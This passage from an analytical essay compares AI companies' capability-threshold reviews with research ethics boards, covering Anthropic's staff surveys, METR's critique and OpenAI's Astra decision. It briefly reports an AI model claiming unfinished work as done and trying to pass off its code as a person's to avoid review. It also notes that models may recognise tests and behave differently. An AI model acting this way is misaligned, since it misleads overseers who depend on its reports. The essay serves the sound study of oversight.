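Each company's own precedents will probably make decisions differ more between companies. OpenAI and Anthropic already define their thresholds for AI self-improvement differently. Each company interprets its own wording, mostly in private, and builds on its earlier interpretations.

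The Harvard Medical School Center for Bioethics' *Is IRB variability really a bad thing?* defends some variation between IRBs because boards may be adapting a study to the needs of the local population, and because centralisation can't remove moral disagreement. That defence works reasonably well for deployment decisions, since companies have different customers and safeguards and may weigh benefits differently. It is much weaker for threshold decisions, because if two companies apply the same threshold to equally capable models and reach different answers, at least one of them is wrong.

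Disagreement between review committees is also more dangerous in AI than in medicine, because one lax developer can endanger people everywhere. Suppose five companies each have a model over the same threshold, and each has a 20% chance of failing to detect this. If their mistakes are independent, there is a 67% chance that at least one company will release its model with only ordinary protections. If all five rely on the same tests and make the same mistakes, the chance falls to 20%, but when one company misses the crossing, they all do, and none can warn the others.

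Companies could reduce the divergence without adopting identical tests by exchanging their written decisions, as AEREO hopes IRBs will. They would have to leave out details that could help someone build a weapon or attack a system, but they could still explain how they interpreted an ambiguous threshold and what evidence persuaded them. A competitor facing the same question would then at least know if it was departing from an earlier answer.

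## Whether engineers' judgments can be pooled into a reliable decision

A company that doesn't want to depend on one committee could ask its engineers and combine their answers. Anthropic came close to doing this in February 2026. Its automated tests could no longer show that Claude Opus 4.6 fell short of an entry-level researcher, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. Anthropic published the results, and an outside organisation then examined the questions.

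### Sixteen employees and one question

Opus 4.6 had passed most of the tests for what was then Anthropic's threshold for automated research. In one, it made a piece of code run 427 times faster. Anthropic thought an expert would need about 40 hours to make it 300 times faster. The model used an experimental scaffold (the software that lets a model use tools and work through long tasks) and did less than half as well with the standard one.

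However, these tests used short, well-defined tasks. A junior researcher also has to manage a vague project for a week and work out what matters to the company. Nobody had a good test of those skills, so Anthropic asked people who used the model at work.

The 16 survey respondents judged whether improvements to scaffolding and tools had a greater than 50% chance of turning Opus 4.6 into a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model, 11 said this was unlikely, three said it was likely, and two said the model could already do the job.

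Five of the 16 respondents, nearly a third, had given an answer that suggested the model had crossed the threshold. Some of their other answers were inconsistent with this, such as a very low estimate of how much the model helped them. Anthropic contacted all five and reported that each either had an easier or different threshold in mind or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. It then announced that none of the 16 believed the model met the threshold.

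The answers were evidence for the Responsible Scaling Officer to consider, and Anthropic hadn't fixed in advance how many "yes" answers would matter. It said only that it would expect many, across most kinds of work, if a model had crossed the threshold. The officer could also read the respondents' comments. Several thought the model had enough "raw power" for the job and, with some help, sometimes finished a week's work in less than a day, but they also thought it lacked taste and lost track of large codebases.

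Anthropic admitted that its case was "more tenuous than for any previous model". But crossing the threshold would have required only a level of security that Anthropic already applied and a written report arguing that it had controlled the risk of the model pursuing its own goals. Anthropic had already promised in November 2025 to write such reports for stronger models, so that it could comply with its policy without settling close cases. The respondents were therefore under less pressure than if a "yes" could have stopped a training run.

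### METR's criticisms

METR, the AI evaluation nonprofit, reviewed the part of Anthropic's February Risk Report that relied on the survey and concluded that the survey provided little evidence about the overall level of risk (*Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, 2026).

One of METR's more serious criticisms was that the lowest probability a respondent could choose was "under 50%". An engineer who put the chance of a crossing at 1% would have picked the same option as one who put it at 45%. If all 16 had put it at 40%, Anthropic could still have reported that none of them believed the model met the threshold, which would be a poor basis for ruling out a crossing.

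The survey's wording also leaned towards a "no", and respondents could easily tell which answer the company expected. The stricter safety level at stake was named in the title, and staff read in the opening that their answers would be a main input on ruling that level in or out. The crucial question was in a table about abilities that "we don't expect to see" in the next three months. METR considered this a minor problem and didn't object to telling people the survey's purpose.

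METR also objected that Anthropic followed up only on the worrying answers, since employees may feel more pressure to give a reassuring answer in a conversation than on a form. METR saw only summaries of these conversations, but had no reason to think that anyone had pressed employees hard. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, an AI governance researcher quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.6*, was more worried and saw "clear potential for groupthink and professional/social pressure".

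Selective follow-up can bias the result even without pressure. Suppose that 4 of 16 engineers think a model has crossed the threshold and 12 think it hasn't, but a quarter of each group misreads the question and gives the opposite answer. The survey will have six "yes" answers, three of them mistaken. If the company questions only those six, it will correct the three mistakes and report that three engineers think the model has crossed, missing the fourth, who said "no" by mistake. Anthropic could have avoided this in its own survey by also questioning the 11 engineers who gave reassuring answers, or a random sample of them.

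The published result was also inaccurate. One of the five never directly said that the chance was below 50%, although Anthropic told METR that this person "was clearly answering something different". METR's more accurate version was that 15 participants put the chance below 50% after the follow-up and one didn't answer directly. The Risk Report also left out the word "modest", which the survey had used to describe the scaffolding improvements. This made the result sound slightly stronger than it was, because respondents had considered only modest improvements.

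METR counted the small sample as a minor weakness. Even if Anthropic had chosen its 16 respondents at random and all had sincerely said "no", as many as 17% of the technical staff could still have disagreed, at the 95% confidence level.

Even a perfect survey would have left a gap in Anthropic's argument. Respondents judged whether the model could fully replace a researcher, but a model could speed up AI progress dramatically without doing so. METR gives the example of models that do all the engineering, experiments and analysis while people choose the research direction.

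METR nevertheless agreed that the risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research was very low. It relied on its own evaluations and on months of public use without any credible report of the model automating a dangerous field of research. So Anthropic probably made the right decision, but some of the best evidence for it appeared only after the release. A company that has to decide before releasing a much more dangerous model can't wait for that kind of evidence.

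### The terms of the review

METR's official review began on March 6, 2026, a month after Anthropic released the model. Anthropic gave a small METR team a confidential document with the survey questions and details of the follow-up, and let it question staff in a shared chat channel. METR sent a list of its disagreements on March 25 and a draft on April 14.

A nondisclosure agreement covered the work, and Anthropic could have redacted sensitive information or vetoed publication. It did neither, and a veto would have been noticeable because Anthropic had let METR say publicly that a review was under way. METR still wants to drop the general veto from future reviews. It is right to, because readers can't know whether a company with a veto has blocked unfavorable reviews.

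Anthropic responded by preparing corrections. METR wrote one version of its review for the report as it stood on April 27 and another that assumed Anthropic would make the corrections. The second version drops the objections about the missing word and the respondent who didn't answer directly. It keeps the criticism of the 50% option, because correcting the description of the survey couldn't supply probabilities that Anthropic had never asked for.

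### The surveys before and after

Anthropic had run a survey for the previous model, Claude Opus 4.5, that was better designed in some respects. The model's *System Card* (2025) reports that 18 employees each spent more than two hours testing it on their own work, taking notes and keeping transcripts. Most were among the 30 heaviest users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. None thought the model had crossed the threshold, although two described it as a near-complete replacement for an entry-level researcher, with significant caveats.

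Anthropic also decided in advance how to interpret that survey. It would treat the results as evidence against a crossing if fewer than half the participants thought the model could completely automate a junior researcher's job and the median estimate of how much it boosted productivity was below threefold. Setting a rule in advance makes it harder to reinterpret an awkward result. But this rule was much too lenient, since eight of the 18 participants could have said the model was already able to do the job and the results could still have counted as evidence against a crossing.

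For Opus 4.6, Anthropic dropped the rule and sought a wider range of staff, including people who maintain its infrastructure. Anthropic noted that heavy users may do work that is unusually easy to automate, while light users may not know what the model can do. But changing the sample made it hard to compare the two models. The average estimate of the productivity gain fell from 220% to 152%, probably because Anthropic had asked fewer enthusiasts, not because the newer model was less useful.

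The next survey, for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, had 18 respondents. Anthropic reported that one thought the model was already a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher or engineer, and that four gave it a 50% chance of becoming one with three months of work on its scaffolding. This time Anthropic held no follow-up conversations. It suspected that such conversations would have lowered these numbers, but published them unchanged, which was an improvement.

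| Model | Respondents | Initial answers about replacing an entry-level researcher | How Anthropic used the survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 18, mostly heavy users | None said it could; two said it nearly could | Alongside test scores just over the warning levels |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 16, from a wider range of roles | Two said already; three said likely within three months | As the main evidence, after follow-up |
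| Claude Mythos Preview | 18 | One said already; four saw a 50% chance within three months | As supporting evidence |

Mythos Preview was much more capable than Opus 4.6, yet the share of worrying first answers was no higher. This may be due to chance, because there were so few respondents, or to the different wording. People may also adjust their idea of an entry-level researcher as models improve, much as Levari's volunteers changed their idea of an unethical study.

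Anthropic thought the Mythos Preview survey results were consistent with the model being unable to replace an entry-level researcher. Mowshowitz's *Claude Mythos The System Card* objects that the results didn't rule out the opposite either. That objection is hard to answer when a survey is meant to rule something out. By then, however, Anthropic had replaced the threshold used in the survey with a more demanding one, so a "yes" wouldn't have meant that the model had crossed the new threshold.

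Staff also estimated that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive as without AI. This was an average, not a median, but it was well above the threefold line in the Opus 4.5 rule. Anthropic argued that faster individual work doesn't speed up progress by the same amount, partly because researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. It calculated that doubling the pace of progress this way would take roughly ten times the boost that staff reported. The argument is plausible, but Anthropic made it after the number had gone up. It would have been more convincing if Anthropic had stated in advance what figure would change its mind.

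### What replaced the surveys

Anthropic concluded that Mythos Preview had not crossed the threshold mainly because staff had used the model extensively and it didn't seem close to replacing them, especially the senior ones. Anthropic described this as a qualitative judgment by the Responsible Scaling Officer, who had talked to employees and watched how research was going. It admitted that the basis for this judgment was "inherently difficult" to make legible.

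Anthropic gave the same main reason for Claude Mythos 5 and supported it with failures from a sample of 886 everyday uses. In 41 of those uses, the model had stated an unverified guess as fact, and in 16 it had reported work as finished or checked when it wasn't. In one case, it tried to pass off its own code as a person's to avoid a second review. An outsider can learn more from these examples than from a count of opinions. But Anthropic gave no comparable figures for its researchers, who presumably also state guesses as facts sometimes.

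According to the *System Card* (Anthropic, 2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model, daily use was still the most significant factor in Anthropic's decision in September 2026. Anthropic did not list a staff survey among its main reasons. It did have a new test, CoBench, in which the model receives a snapshot of the company's code, logs and internal messages from a past date and has to diagnose a problem that engineers later solved. Anthropic thinks a model that could fully replace its research staff would score at least 85%, and Mythos 5.1 scored below that.

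CoBench makes good use of what engineers know because it takes its answers from their past work instead of asking how impressed they are. But it covers only one part of research, and for the rest Anthropic still depends on staff impressions. The public now gets one executive's summary of those impressions instead of a table of answers. METR could criticise the Opus 4.6 survey because it had questions and a count, but an outsider can do much less with a statement that the model doesn't seem close. Even METR's outside assessment of Mythos 5.1 relied partly on what staff said, through a questionnaire and an interview with an Anthropic employee.

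### Why engineers may misjudge a model

METR doubted the survey partly because of its own research on how well people judge AI's effect on their work. In a trial published in July 2025, 16 experienced developers of large open-source projects supplied 246 real tasks, and METR randomly decided for each task whether the developer could use AI tools. Beforehand, the developers expected AI to cut the time they needed by 24%. Afterwards, they believed it had cut their time by 20%. Tasks actually took 19% longer when developers could use AI.

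The developers were wrong about the direction of the effect even after doing the work. Waiting for the model and correcting its code took time but perhaps didn't feel like effort. An Anthropic engineer who reports that their productivity has doubled could be making the same mistake.

The trial tested early-2025 tools, which are now badly out of date. METR began a larger trial in August 2025 and reported in February 2026 that AI now seemed to save time, about 18% for developers who had taken part before and 4% for new recruits, although neither result was clearly different from zero. METR considered these figures unreliable because some developers no longer wanted to work without AI, and 30% to 50% said they had withheld tasks they didn't want to do without it. The new trial therefore probably missed the tasks where AI helped most and understated the benefit.

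In the first trial, developers overestimated how much AI helped them. If Anthropic's staff do the same, Opus 4.6 was even further from replacing a researcher than they thought, which strengthens the survey's conclusion that it had not crossed the threshold. The trial therefore gives good reason to distrust the size of any estimate, but little reason to think that Anthropic failed to notice a model crossing the threshold.

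Engineers could easily make the opposite error when asked about the next three months, because they have to imagine tools that nobody has built yet. METR was especially sceptical that people could judge the limits of a model they hadn't used for long. Someone who knew only the standard scaffold would have had no reason to expect that a different one could more than double the model's score on the code-speed test.

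Staff can also be too impressed by a new model. In the first weeks of using Mythos Preview, employees claimed several times that it had independently made a major research contribution. Anthropic investigated and found that the contributions were real but smaller than they had seemed, and that in some cases the model had carried out a person's plan. Anthropic acknowledged that it had checked only the positive claims, so it did not look for cases where staff had given the model too little credit.

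### Independent answers

Averaging can't cancel out mistakes that everyone shares, and a formula shows how much this matters. If the errors of *n* people have the same variance σ² and an average correlation ρ, the error of their average has a variance of:

σ² × (ρ + (1 − ρ) ÷ n)

With 16 people whose errors have a correlation of 0.2, the variance of their average judgment is a quarter of σ², the same as for four independent people. Adding more colleagues barely helps, since even an unlimited number would only match five independent people. METR's recommendation of a larger sample is sensible, but Anthropic would gain more by finding people whose mistakes differ, for instance because they use different scaffolds or work on different problems.

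Discussion makes errors more alike. In 2011 Jan Lorenz and colleagues described an experiment in which 144 students estimated facts such as Switzerland's population density. Students who saw one another's estimates gave more similar answers and became more confident, but the group didn't become more accurate. A company should therefore collect answers before staff compare notes or hear what their managers think. Discussion can still help afterwards. In a forecasting tournament that US intelligence agencies sponsored from 2011, people who shared information in teams but submitted separate forecasts predicted world events better than people working alone.

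Anonymity would help too, since it is easier to give an unwelcome answer if nobody can trace it. The Delphi method, which researchers at the RAND Corporation developed in the 1950s, collects anonymous estimates, shows everyone a summary with the reasons, and lets people revise their estimates in private over several rounds. Anthropic could have used it to clear up the confusion about the threshold without sending direct messages to the five people who gave worrying answers. If an outside organisation ran the rounds, staff could explain their answers without managers learning who had said what. In a group of 16, though, a detailed comment may still identify its author.

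### Numbers that someone can check

Respondents should give probabilities, because words like "unlikely" mean different things to different people. In 1951 American intelligence analysts warned of a "serious possibility" that the Soviet bloc would attack Yugoslavia. Sherman Kent, one of the officials responsible, later asked his colleagues what odds they had meant, and their answers ranged from 20% to 80%. METR suggests letting staff enter any percentage, or at least adding an option such as "under 1%".

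If engineers state their judgments as probabilities, a company can also find out whose judgment deserves trust. Forecasting researchers often use the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the probability someone gave and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. An engineer who gave a 10% chance scores 0.01 if the event doesn't happen and 0.81 if it does, while one who said 40% scores 0.16 or 0.36. Over many questions, people score best by being both confident and right, and a confident forecast that turns out wrong raises their score much more than a less confident one.

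Engineers' judgments can be pooled reliably only if the questions have clear answers. People may never agree on exactly when a model could replace a junior researcher, but Anthropic could ask whether the model will complete a particular week-long project without help by a certain date, then try it. After twenty such questions, the company would know which engineers tend to underestimate new models and could give their reassurances less weight. The original survey also included a forecast about the next three months, so Anthropic could have checked in May 2026 how accurate the 16 respondents had been.

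Averaging engineers' judgments can also hide the most important ones. If two of 16 engineers have gotten a model to do a job, the model can do it, even if the other 14 have failed. The two may have found a better scaffold. When two respondents said that Opus 4.6 could already replace an entry-level researcher, Anthropic asked them what they had meant. It could also have asked each of them to get the model to do a junior researcher's next project.

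## How much delay review causes

Every check on a threshold decision takes time, and AI companies release new models every few months. Requiring outside approval seems to slow software teams down, but the surveys that found this did not track individual reviews. Research ethics committees keep dated files that show how long each review took and who delayed it.

### How long a board takes

Researchers examined the records of 277 studies at ten large IRBs run by the US Department of Veterans Affairs. Review took 112 days on average, and few boards came near the 60-day goal that an expert panel had set. After allowing for the type of review, the slowest board took about 100 days longer than the fastest.

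Expedited reviews took 44 days less than full-board reviews. Studies exempt from ordinary review because of their low risk took about as long as full-board ones, largely because a separate research committee also had to approve them. But expedited review doesn't always save time. When 68 hospitals considered the same study, the median approval time was 30 days for expedited review and 25 for full-board review, and individual approvals took between one and 303 days, according to *IRB differences hamper multicenter trials*.

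The board spends much of this time waiting for other people. At one Veterans Affairs hospital, researchers who were slow to answer requests for changes caused 80% of the extreme delays. Other institutions have published how much of their review time was spent with the board and how much with others.

| Reviews | Average total | With the committee or its office | With researchers and others |
|---|---|---|---|
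| New South Wales, 2012 | 77 days | 45 days | 32 days |
| Mount Sinai, full board, 2025 | 93 days | 44 days | 49 days |
| Mount Sinai, expedited, 2025 | 64 days | 26 days | 38 days |

The Australian figures come from Hunter (2015), *Is research ethics regulation really killing people?*, and the New York figures from Mount Sinai's *IRB Annual Dashboard 2025*. Mount Sinai's review office cut its share of an expedited review from 43 days to 26 in a year, but everyone else involved still took 38 days, so researchers would have waited more than five weeks even if the office had answered instantly.

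Review boards cause some of the delay attributed to researchers when they demand trivial changes, because researchers need time to respond. *Research ethics review at University Eduardo Mondlane (UEM)/Maputo Central Hospital, Mozambique (2013–2016)* reports that a new committee there spent about 26 days on its own steps and 36 days waiting for researchers to reply. It had asked for more information or corrections on over 90% of applications.

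Published average review times are hard to compare because institutions start and stop counting at different points. According to the University of Minnesota's *IRB Performance & Metrics*, the main American accrediting body changed its definition for the figures it released in September 2025, and now counts from submission until the researchers have made every required change.

Before an AI company blames its committee for a delay, it should record separately how long testing took and how long the committee took to decide. If OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group asks for a deep dive, for example, testing may take up most of the following weeks. Adding committee members or meetings would then save very little time.

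### One board instead of many

A trial at thirty hospitals could once need approval from thirty review boards. In *Burdens on Research Imposed by Institutional Review Boards*, Silberman and Kahn found too little evidence to measure the burden of IRB review in general, but concluded that review by several local boards was probably burdensome. The National Institutes of Health began requiring a single board for multi-site studies in 2018 to remove this duplication, and the Common Rule extended the requirement to most other federally funded studies in 2020.

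*The efficiency of single institutional review board review* (2019) compared trials at the same six sites in a network for reproductive medicine. With a single board, the average time for initial review fell from 67 days to 24, but the whole process grew to more than 110 days. Every institution still insisted on approving some parts itself, commonly the wording of the consent form.

A study of brain injuries met similar delays in European hospitals. *How do 66 European institutional review boards approve one protocol* reports a median of 138 days for central approval and 50 for local approval. The median was 98 days in countries where a central approval covered every hospital without further local review, and 189 days where most hospitals also had to carry out an extensive local review. Countries may be faster or slower for other reasons, but the pattern suggests that the second review caused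 much of the delay.

Some evaluations were more favourable to central review. In a trial of flu vaccines, the 13 sites that used a central board got approval in 81 days on average, while the one site that kept its own review took 121 (Vardeny, Hernandez and colleagues, 2019, *Transitioning to the National Institutes of Health single institutional review board model*). However, one site is a poor comparison group, and central review cost more than the estimates for local review. *Observational Study Highlights Differences in IRB Start Up Times* also reports faster approval in newer trials, which used a central board more often, but newer trials may differ in other ways.

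The institution can affect delay as much as the procedure does. *Factors Associated with IRB Review Time in a Non-Federally Funded Study* (Lamers-Johnson, Will and colleagues, 2023) covered 85 sites that all needed approval from the same central board. The sites that used SMART IRB, a standard agreement meant to ease shared review, had the longest median times. Sites in the Midwest settled their local arrangements 129 days faster than those in the South.

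*Implementation of single IRB review for multisite human subjects research* (Green, Goodman and colleagues, 2023) describes a workshop that the organisers of SMART IRB held in March 2022 to find out why the reform was still causing trouble. Participants reported that lead researchers had become go-betweens for the central board and every hospital, usually without training or staff for the job, so applications arrived incomplete and went back and forth. Hospitals remained legally responsible for research on their premises, and many kept reviewing studies they had officially handed over, sometimes in full. Procedures also differed between institutions, so a rule to report a problem promptly could mean within 24 hours at one and ten days at another.

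The participants also wanted more exceptions to single-board review. Most institutions approve low-risk studies in under two weeks, and arranging for a single board to do it can take more work than it saves. However, *Key lessons and strategies for implementing single IRB review* (Johnson, Kasimatis Singleton and colleagues, 2022) reports that research teams handled the process better when they had been through it before.

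The reform is still incomplete in 2026. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates drug trials whoever pays for them, proposed its own single-board rule in September 2022 (FDA, *Institutional Review Boards; Cooperative Research*). On June 22, 2026, the FDA's parent department, the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), launched a programme to speed up clinical trials. Its roadmap, *Operation TrialBlazer* (HHS, 2026), attributes delays to duplicate reviews but says only that the FDA is "considering rulemaking" on a single board. Rulemaking can take more than a year, according to BioCentury's *Tracking FDA’s TrialBlazer reforms* (2026).

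An AI company could easily repeat the hospitals' mistake. If it creates a central review body but the legal, security and product departments all keep their old approvals, the new review will add to the delay. A second approval can be worth the delay when it catches errors, as a one-way veto might, but the company should keep it for that reason, not because a department didn't want to give it up.

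### Does delay cost lives?

In 2011 Carl Schneider, the critic who favors abolishing IRBs, and Simon Whitney, a physician and lawyer, proposed a way to count the people who die because regulation delays research. Their example was ISIS-2, a trial of clot-dissolving treatment and aspirin for heart attacks that enrolled about 17,200 patients between 1985 and 1987. Britain recruited 6,000 of them, while the much larger United States recruited only 400. Rory Collins, one of the trial's leaders, blamed American consent rules, under which patients had to sign a 1,750-word form.

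Whitney and Schneider multiplied four numbers:

lives lost = eligible patients per month × reduction in the death rate × months of delay × increase in use of the treatment

If the United States had recruited as many patients a month as Britain, the trial would have finished eight months sooner. About 19,633 American heart attack patients a month were eligible for the treatment, which lowered their risk of death by about 5.6 percentage points. Its use eventually rose by 75 percentage points. By this calculation, the delay caused 6,538 deaths, although the rounded figures here give slightly more.

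The answer depends heavily on the length of the delay, which nobody observed. Collins himself estimated six months, which lowers the answer to about 4,900. If Americans had joined at the British rate per head of population, the trial would have ended 20 months sooner, and a delay of that length raises the answer above 16,000.

Hunter points out a more basic problem with this example. Most of the delay came from asking patients for informed consent, not from waiting for a committee, and researchers ought to ask for consent whether or not a board makes them. Whitney himself later described the cause as "consent-related delays". We can therefore learn little from the example about the harm caused by 112 days of review.

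ISIS-2 was also exceptional, as Whitney and Schneider acknowledged. Few trials find a treatment that saves so many people with such a common illness, and delaying a trial of a useless drug causes no deaths. The formula also doesn't subtract the deaths and injuries that review prevented, which nobody has measured well.

Hunter's other objection is that researchers do something else while they wait, so review delays particular projects without much reducing the total amount of research. This is a good reply when they have equally valuable work ready, but it is much weaker in an emergency. American trials of COVID-19 treatments had to use a single review board, yet *ACTIV trials* reports that many hospitals added local reviews, and that the government made its exception to the single-board rule in October 2020, well after the trials had been planned.

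An AI company can make the same kind of argument about its models. A model that finds software flaws could help defenders fix them, so each week of delay leaves some systems open to attack. But using the formula requires knowing how well the treatment worked, and a company making a threshold decision doesn't know how much good or harm the model would do.

A more important difference is that a study can't start until the IRB approves it, while an AI model already exists when the review starts, and staff may be using it. A slow IRB at least keeps participants out of danger while it deliberates, but a slow threshold decision protects people only if the company restricts the model in the meantime.

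### The Astra decision, day by day

OpenAI restricted its Astra model before it had a final answer. It also paused some work that summer because of the Hugging Face break-in. *OpenAI Pauses Some Work on New AI Model Over Cybersecurity Concerns* (Li, 2026) dates the break-in to July. The two sets of restrictions are easy to confuse, but OpenAI says Astra wasn't involved in the break-in.

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did | Reason |
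|---|---|---|
| After the July break-in | Paused some frontier training, including some of Astra's, for two weeks | Hugging Face |
| Early August | Tested Astra over a few days and saw a large advance in cyber ability | Threshold |
| August 6 | Concluded that it could not rule out the Critical level | Threshold |
| August 7 | Announced this and paused internal Astra work that lacked stricter controls | Threshold |
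| August 28 | Restarted a large training run it had held back for longer | Mainly Hugging Face |
| September 1 | Confirmed that Astra had reached the Critical level | Threshold |
| September 3 | Released the model | Deployment decision |

Under the August 7 restrictions, OpenAI paused only the activities that didn't yet meet its new security requirements, not all development. The requirements included isolated test environments, limited access to networks and tools, and better protection against theft of the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). It also began monitoring every use of Astra as an agent, including in training and evaluation, with a security response that could interrupt dangerous activity.

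OpenAI then spent more than three weeks gathering evidence. During OpenAI's new test of 20 recently disclosed browser flaws, Astra found and exploited two more that nobody had reported. In the trials that experts watched, it broke out of a hardened browser and, separately, took full control of a hardened operating system from an ordinary user's account.

The final answer came 26 days after the provisional one. The model was released two days later, after the board's safety committee had reportedly cleared it. At first, only a small group of testers could use its most advanced cyber abilities, as Fried (2026) reports in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber capabilities*.

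This is shorter than the 112 days an average Veterans Affairs review takes, but the two periods are measured from different points. An IRB review is counted from the day the application arrives, whereas OpenAI's is counted from August 6, when the company reached its first conclusion. The threshold review also may not have delayed the release by 28 days. OpenAI says it delayed parts of Astra's development and release over "several weeks" while it strengthened its protections, but it hasn't said when it would otherwise have released the model, or how much of the wait was due to the break-in.

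### Protection before the final answer

Because OpenAI acted on a provisional finding, the new controls took effect 25 days before it was sure that Astra needed them. If it had waited for certainty, staff could have kept using a model at the Critical level under the old controls for most of August. Safety depends on how soon the safeguards start, and a careful final review can then take weeks longer without adding risk.

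A simple calculation shows when a company should act early. Let *p* be the probability that the model has crossed the threshold, *H* the expected harm from each day without extra safeguards if it has, and *C* the daily cost of those safeguards. If the safeguards work, the company should start them when

*p* × *H* > *C*

If there is a 10% chance that a model has crossed the threshold, early safeguards are worth having when the harm they would prevent is more than ten times the loss they cause. Nobody can put an exact figure on the harm from a model that can break into well-defended systems, but it could plausibly be far more than ten times the loss from pausing some experiments. If the alarm turns out to be false, the company can lift the restrictions.

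This works only if the first warning comes early. If a company tests a model every four weeks, a model that becomes dangerous between tests will stay undetected for two weeks on average before the next test can reveal the danger. The company can shorten this delay by testing more often, but not by speeding up the committee.

The safeguards also have to be ready. OpenAI was still putting some of its controls in place when it announced its finding, so it had to pause the work that lacked them. A company with no controls ready would have to stop nearly everything or continue without them, so its executives might be slower to admit that they couldn't rule out a crossing.

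A provisional finding helps least when a model is already in wide internal use. By then hundreds of employees may have given it access to code, passwords and systems, and it may already have done damage. Restricting it would interrupt their work, so managers would ask for exceptions, and each exception would leave part of the risk in place. The Hugging Face break-in began in a test environment, which shows that a model can harm outsiders without a public release.

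OpenAI now requires models like Astra to pass an alignment evaluation before staff can use them, according to its *Safety overview* (2026). This evaluation checks how a model behaves, not what it can do. A company could also run its quickest capability tests at this point, and give only a small group access to the model, under strict controls, until the results were in.

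## How each arrangement can be gamed

Between January 2008 and March 2009, investigators at the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which examines federal programmes for Congress, asked three institutional review boards (IRBs) for permission to test a fictitious medical device on people. They also invented a manufacturer with only a mailbox for an address and a researcher with a forged medical licence. *Human Subjects Research* (Kutz, 2009) reports that two boards rejected the study and one approved it unanimously.

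### The device that didn't exist

The device, Adhesiabloc, was a gel for use inside the body after surgery. According to The Scientist's *Trial safety lacking, says GAO*, the investigators modelled it on a real product that the FDA had pulled from sale. They kept parts of the study plan vague and falsely claimed that the FDA had already cleared the gel for sale.

Coast IRB, a commercial board in Colorado, asked for little more than a consent form that a fifth-grader could read. In its minutes, the board described the gel as "probably very safe". It took the supposed FDA clearance as evidence that the gel needed no further risk assessment, although a search of the FDA's public database would have turned up no such clearance. The study plan mentioned animal tests, and the board approved the plan without seeing the results.

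The boards that refused were Argus IRB and Fox IRB, according to *Sting Operation Exposes Gaps in Oversight of Human Experiments* (2012). One asked for the animal results and the other for the diagram on which the surgeon would record incisions. The investigators lacked the expertise to invent convincing answers, so they withdrew. A member of one board later called the study the "riskiest thing I've ever seen on this board". But none of the three boards questioned the forged licence.

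The investigators also invented a review board. They registered it with the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) through an online form and advertised it with the slogan "Fast Approval!" A real company sent the board an application to add a clinic to a trial involving invasive surgery, and five others enquired. HHS then accepted the fake board as the reviewer for the fake manufacturer, which made the manufacturer eligible to apply for federal research money. Three HHS employees were handling about 600 registrations and applications a month, and the department didn't verify the information. Even so, staff at one of the boards that refused said the manufacturer's HHS number had made it look credible.

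According to BioWorld, Coast protested that no real sponsor had ever defrauded it and that the GAO had broken the law by doing so. Coast closed soon afterwards. In a statement quoted by ProPublica, it said it had thought its members' professional credentials protected the system well.

Three boards are too few to show how often this would work, and the investigators chose them because their initial paperwork was light. AI developers' staff are also unlikely to forge anything. But the boards that refused the study asked for the evidence behind the claims. They didn't need to suspect fraud to do that, and the same request would work equally well against an honest team that had fooled itself.

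### Finding an easier reviewer

A real sponsor could also look for boards with light paperwork, or apply to several and use whichever approval it got. Suppose each board would wrongly approve one bad study in three. A sponsor with a bad study would have a 33% chance of approval if it applied to one board, but a 70% chance of at least one approval if it applied to three and their mistakes were independent. Approval is then weak evidence that the study is sound, unless the sponsor has to disclose the refusals.

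A sponsor can also describe a study so that it gets lighter review. A trial of a device that poses a significant risk needs permission from both the FDA and a board, while a trial of a less risky device needs only the board's, so the sponsor gains a lot by persuading the board that the risk is low.

Commercial boards may also be lenient to keep their clients, who can take the next study elsewhere. At the congressional hearing on the undercover test, Representative Bart Stupak accused Coast of caring more about its finances than about patients. But Argus and Fox were commercial boards too, so charging for reviews doesn't make a board approve everything. University boards also have a financial reason to be lenient, since their employers want the grants.

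GAO's *Institutional Review Boards* (2023) reports that independent boards, which belong to no institution that conducts or sponsors research, reviewed 25% of research on certain investigational drugs in 2012 and 48% in 2021. The number of these boards fell over the same period as companies merged, partly because of private equity investment. Sponsors therefore have fewer boards to choose from, but one careless board can now affect many more studies.

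Federal inspectors visit few of the roughly 1,800 organisations that run American IRBs each year. The FDA averaged 133 inspections a year between 2010 and 2021, and the HHS office for research protections aims for three or four routine ones a year. At that rate, visiting every organisation once would take about 13 years. Inspectors check whether boards follow the regulations, and neither agency has assessed how well the boards protect participants. GAO recommended that the agencies work out how to measure this, and HHS agreed.

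### The same tactics without bad faith

An AI developer usually has one committee, so its staff can't look for a more favorable one. They can still choose what the committee sees, often for ordinary reasons such as a deadline or a shortage of computing power.

They have to choose which version of a model to test, for example. An early version may be the only one ready in time, and a version trained to refuse dangerous requests may score badly on a biology test because it won't answer. Neither result shows what the strongest version can do. A report's cutoff date matters too. Since July 2026, Anthropic's Risk Reports have been allowed to describe its models as they stood up to 30 days before publication. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) explains that this makes thorough reports easier to write, because staff don't have to add recent changes at short notice. That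 is reasonable, but the report could omit a stronger model that staff started using in those 30 days.

Weak elicitation can also produce a reassuring result by accident. Anthropic's first policy set specific testing rules, such as using 1% of computing power on elicitation. In October 2024, the company replaced them with a general requirement to match the effort it expected from attackers, because specific methods could become outdated. The new rule is closer to what matters, but the old one was easier to audit. METR has tried asking companies directly. According to its *Progress Report* (2025), OpenAI answered an "assurance checklist" before the release of GPT-5, which made METR more confident that the test results were not misleading. Models may also recognise a test and behave differently, which weakens the evidence no matter who decides.

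An accurate summary can leave out what the reader most needs to know. In August 2026, Anthropic reported publicly that the pace of its AI progress had increased "by less than a factor of 2", when a doubling was part of its threshold for automated research. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) recounts that METR, which had access to the private report, calculated that its figures implied a factor of 1.97. The public statement would also have been true of a factor of 1.2, to which a reader would respond very differently. Anthropic's executives could see the private figures, so this is not evidence that anyone misled them. But a committee that received only the public statement would not have known how close the decision was.

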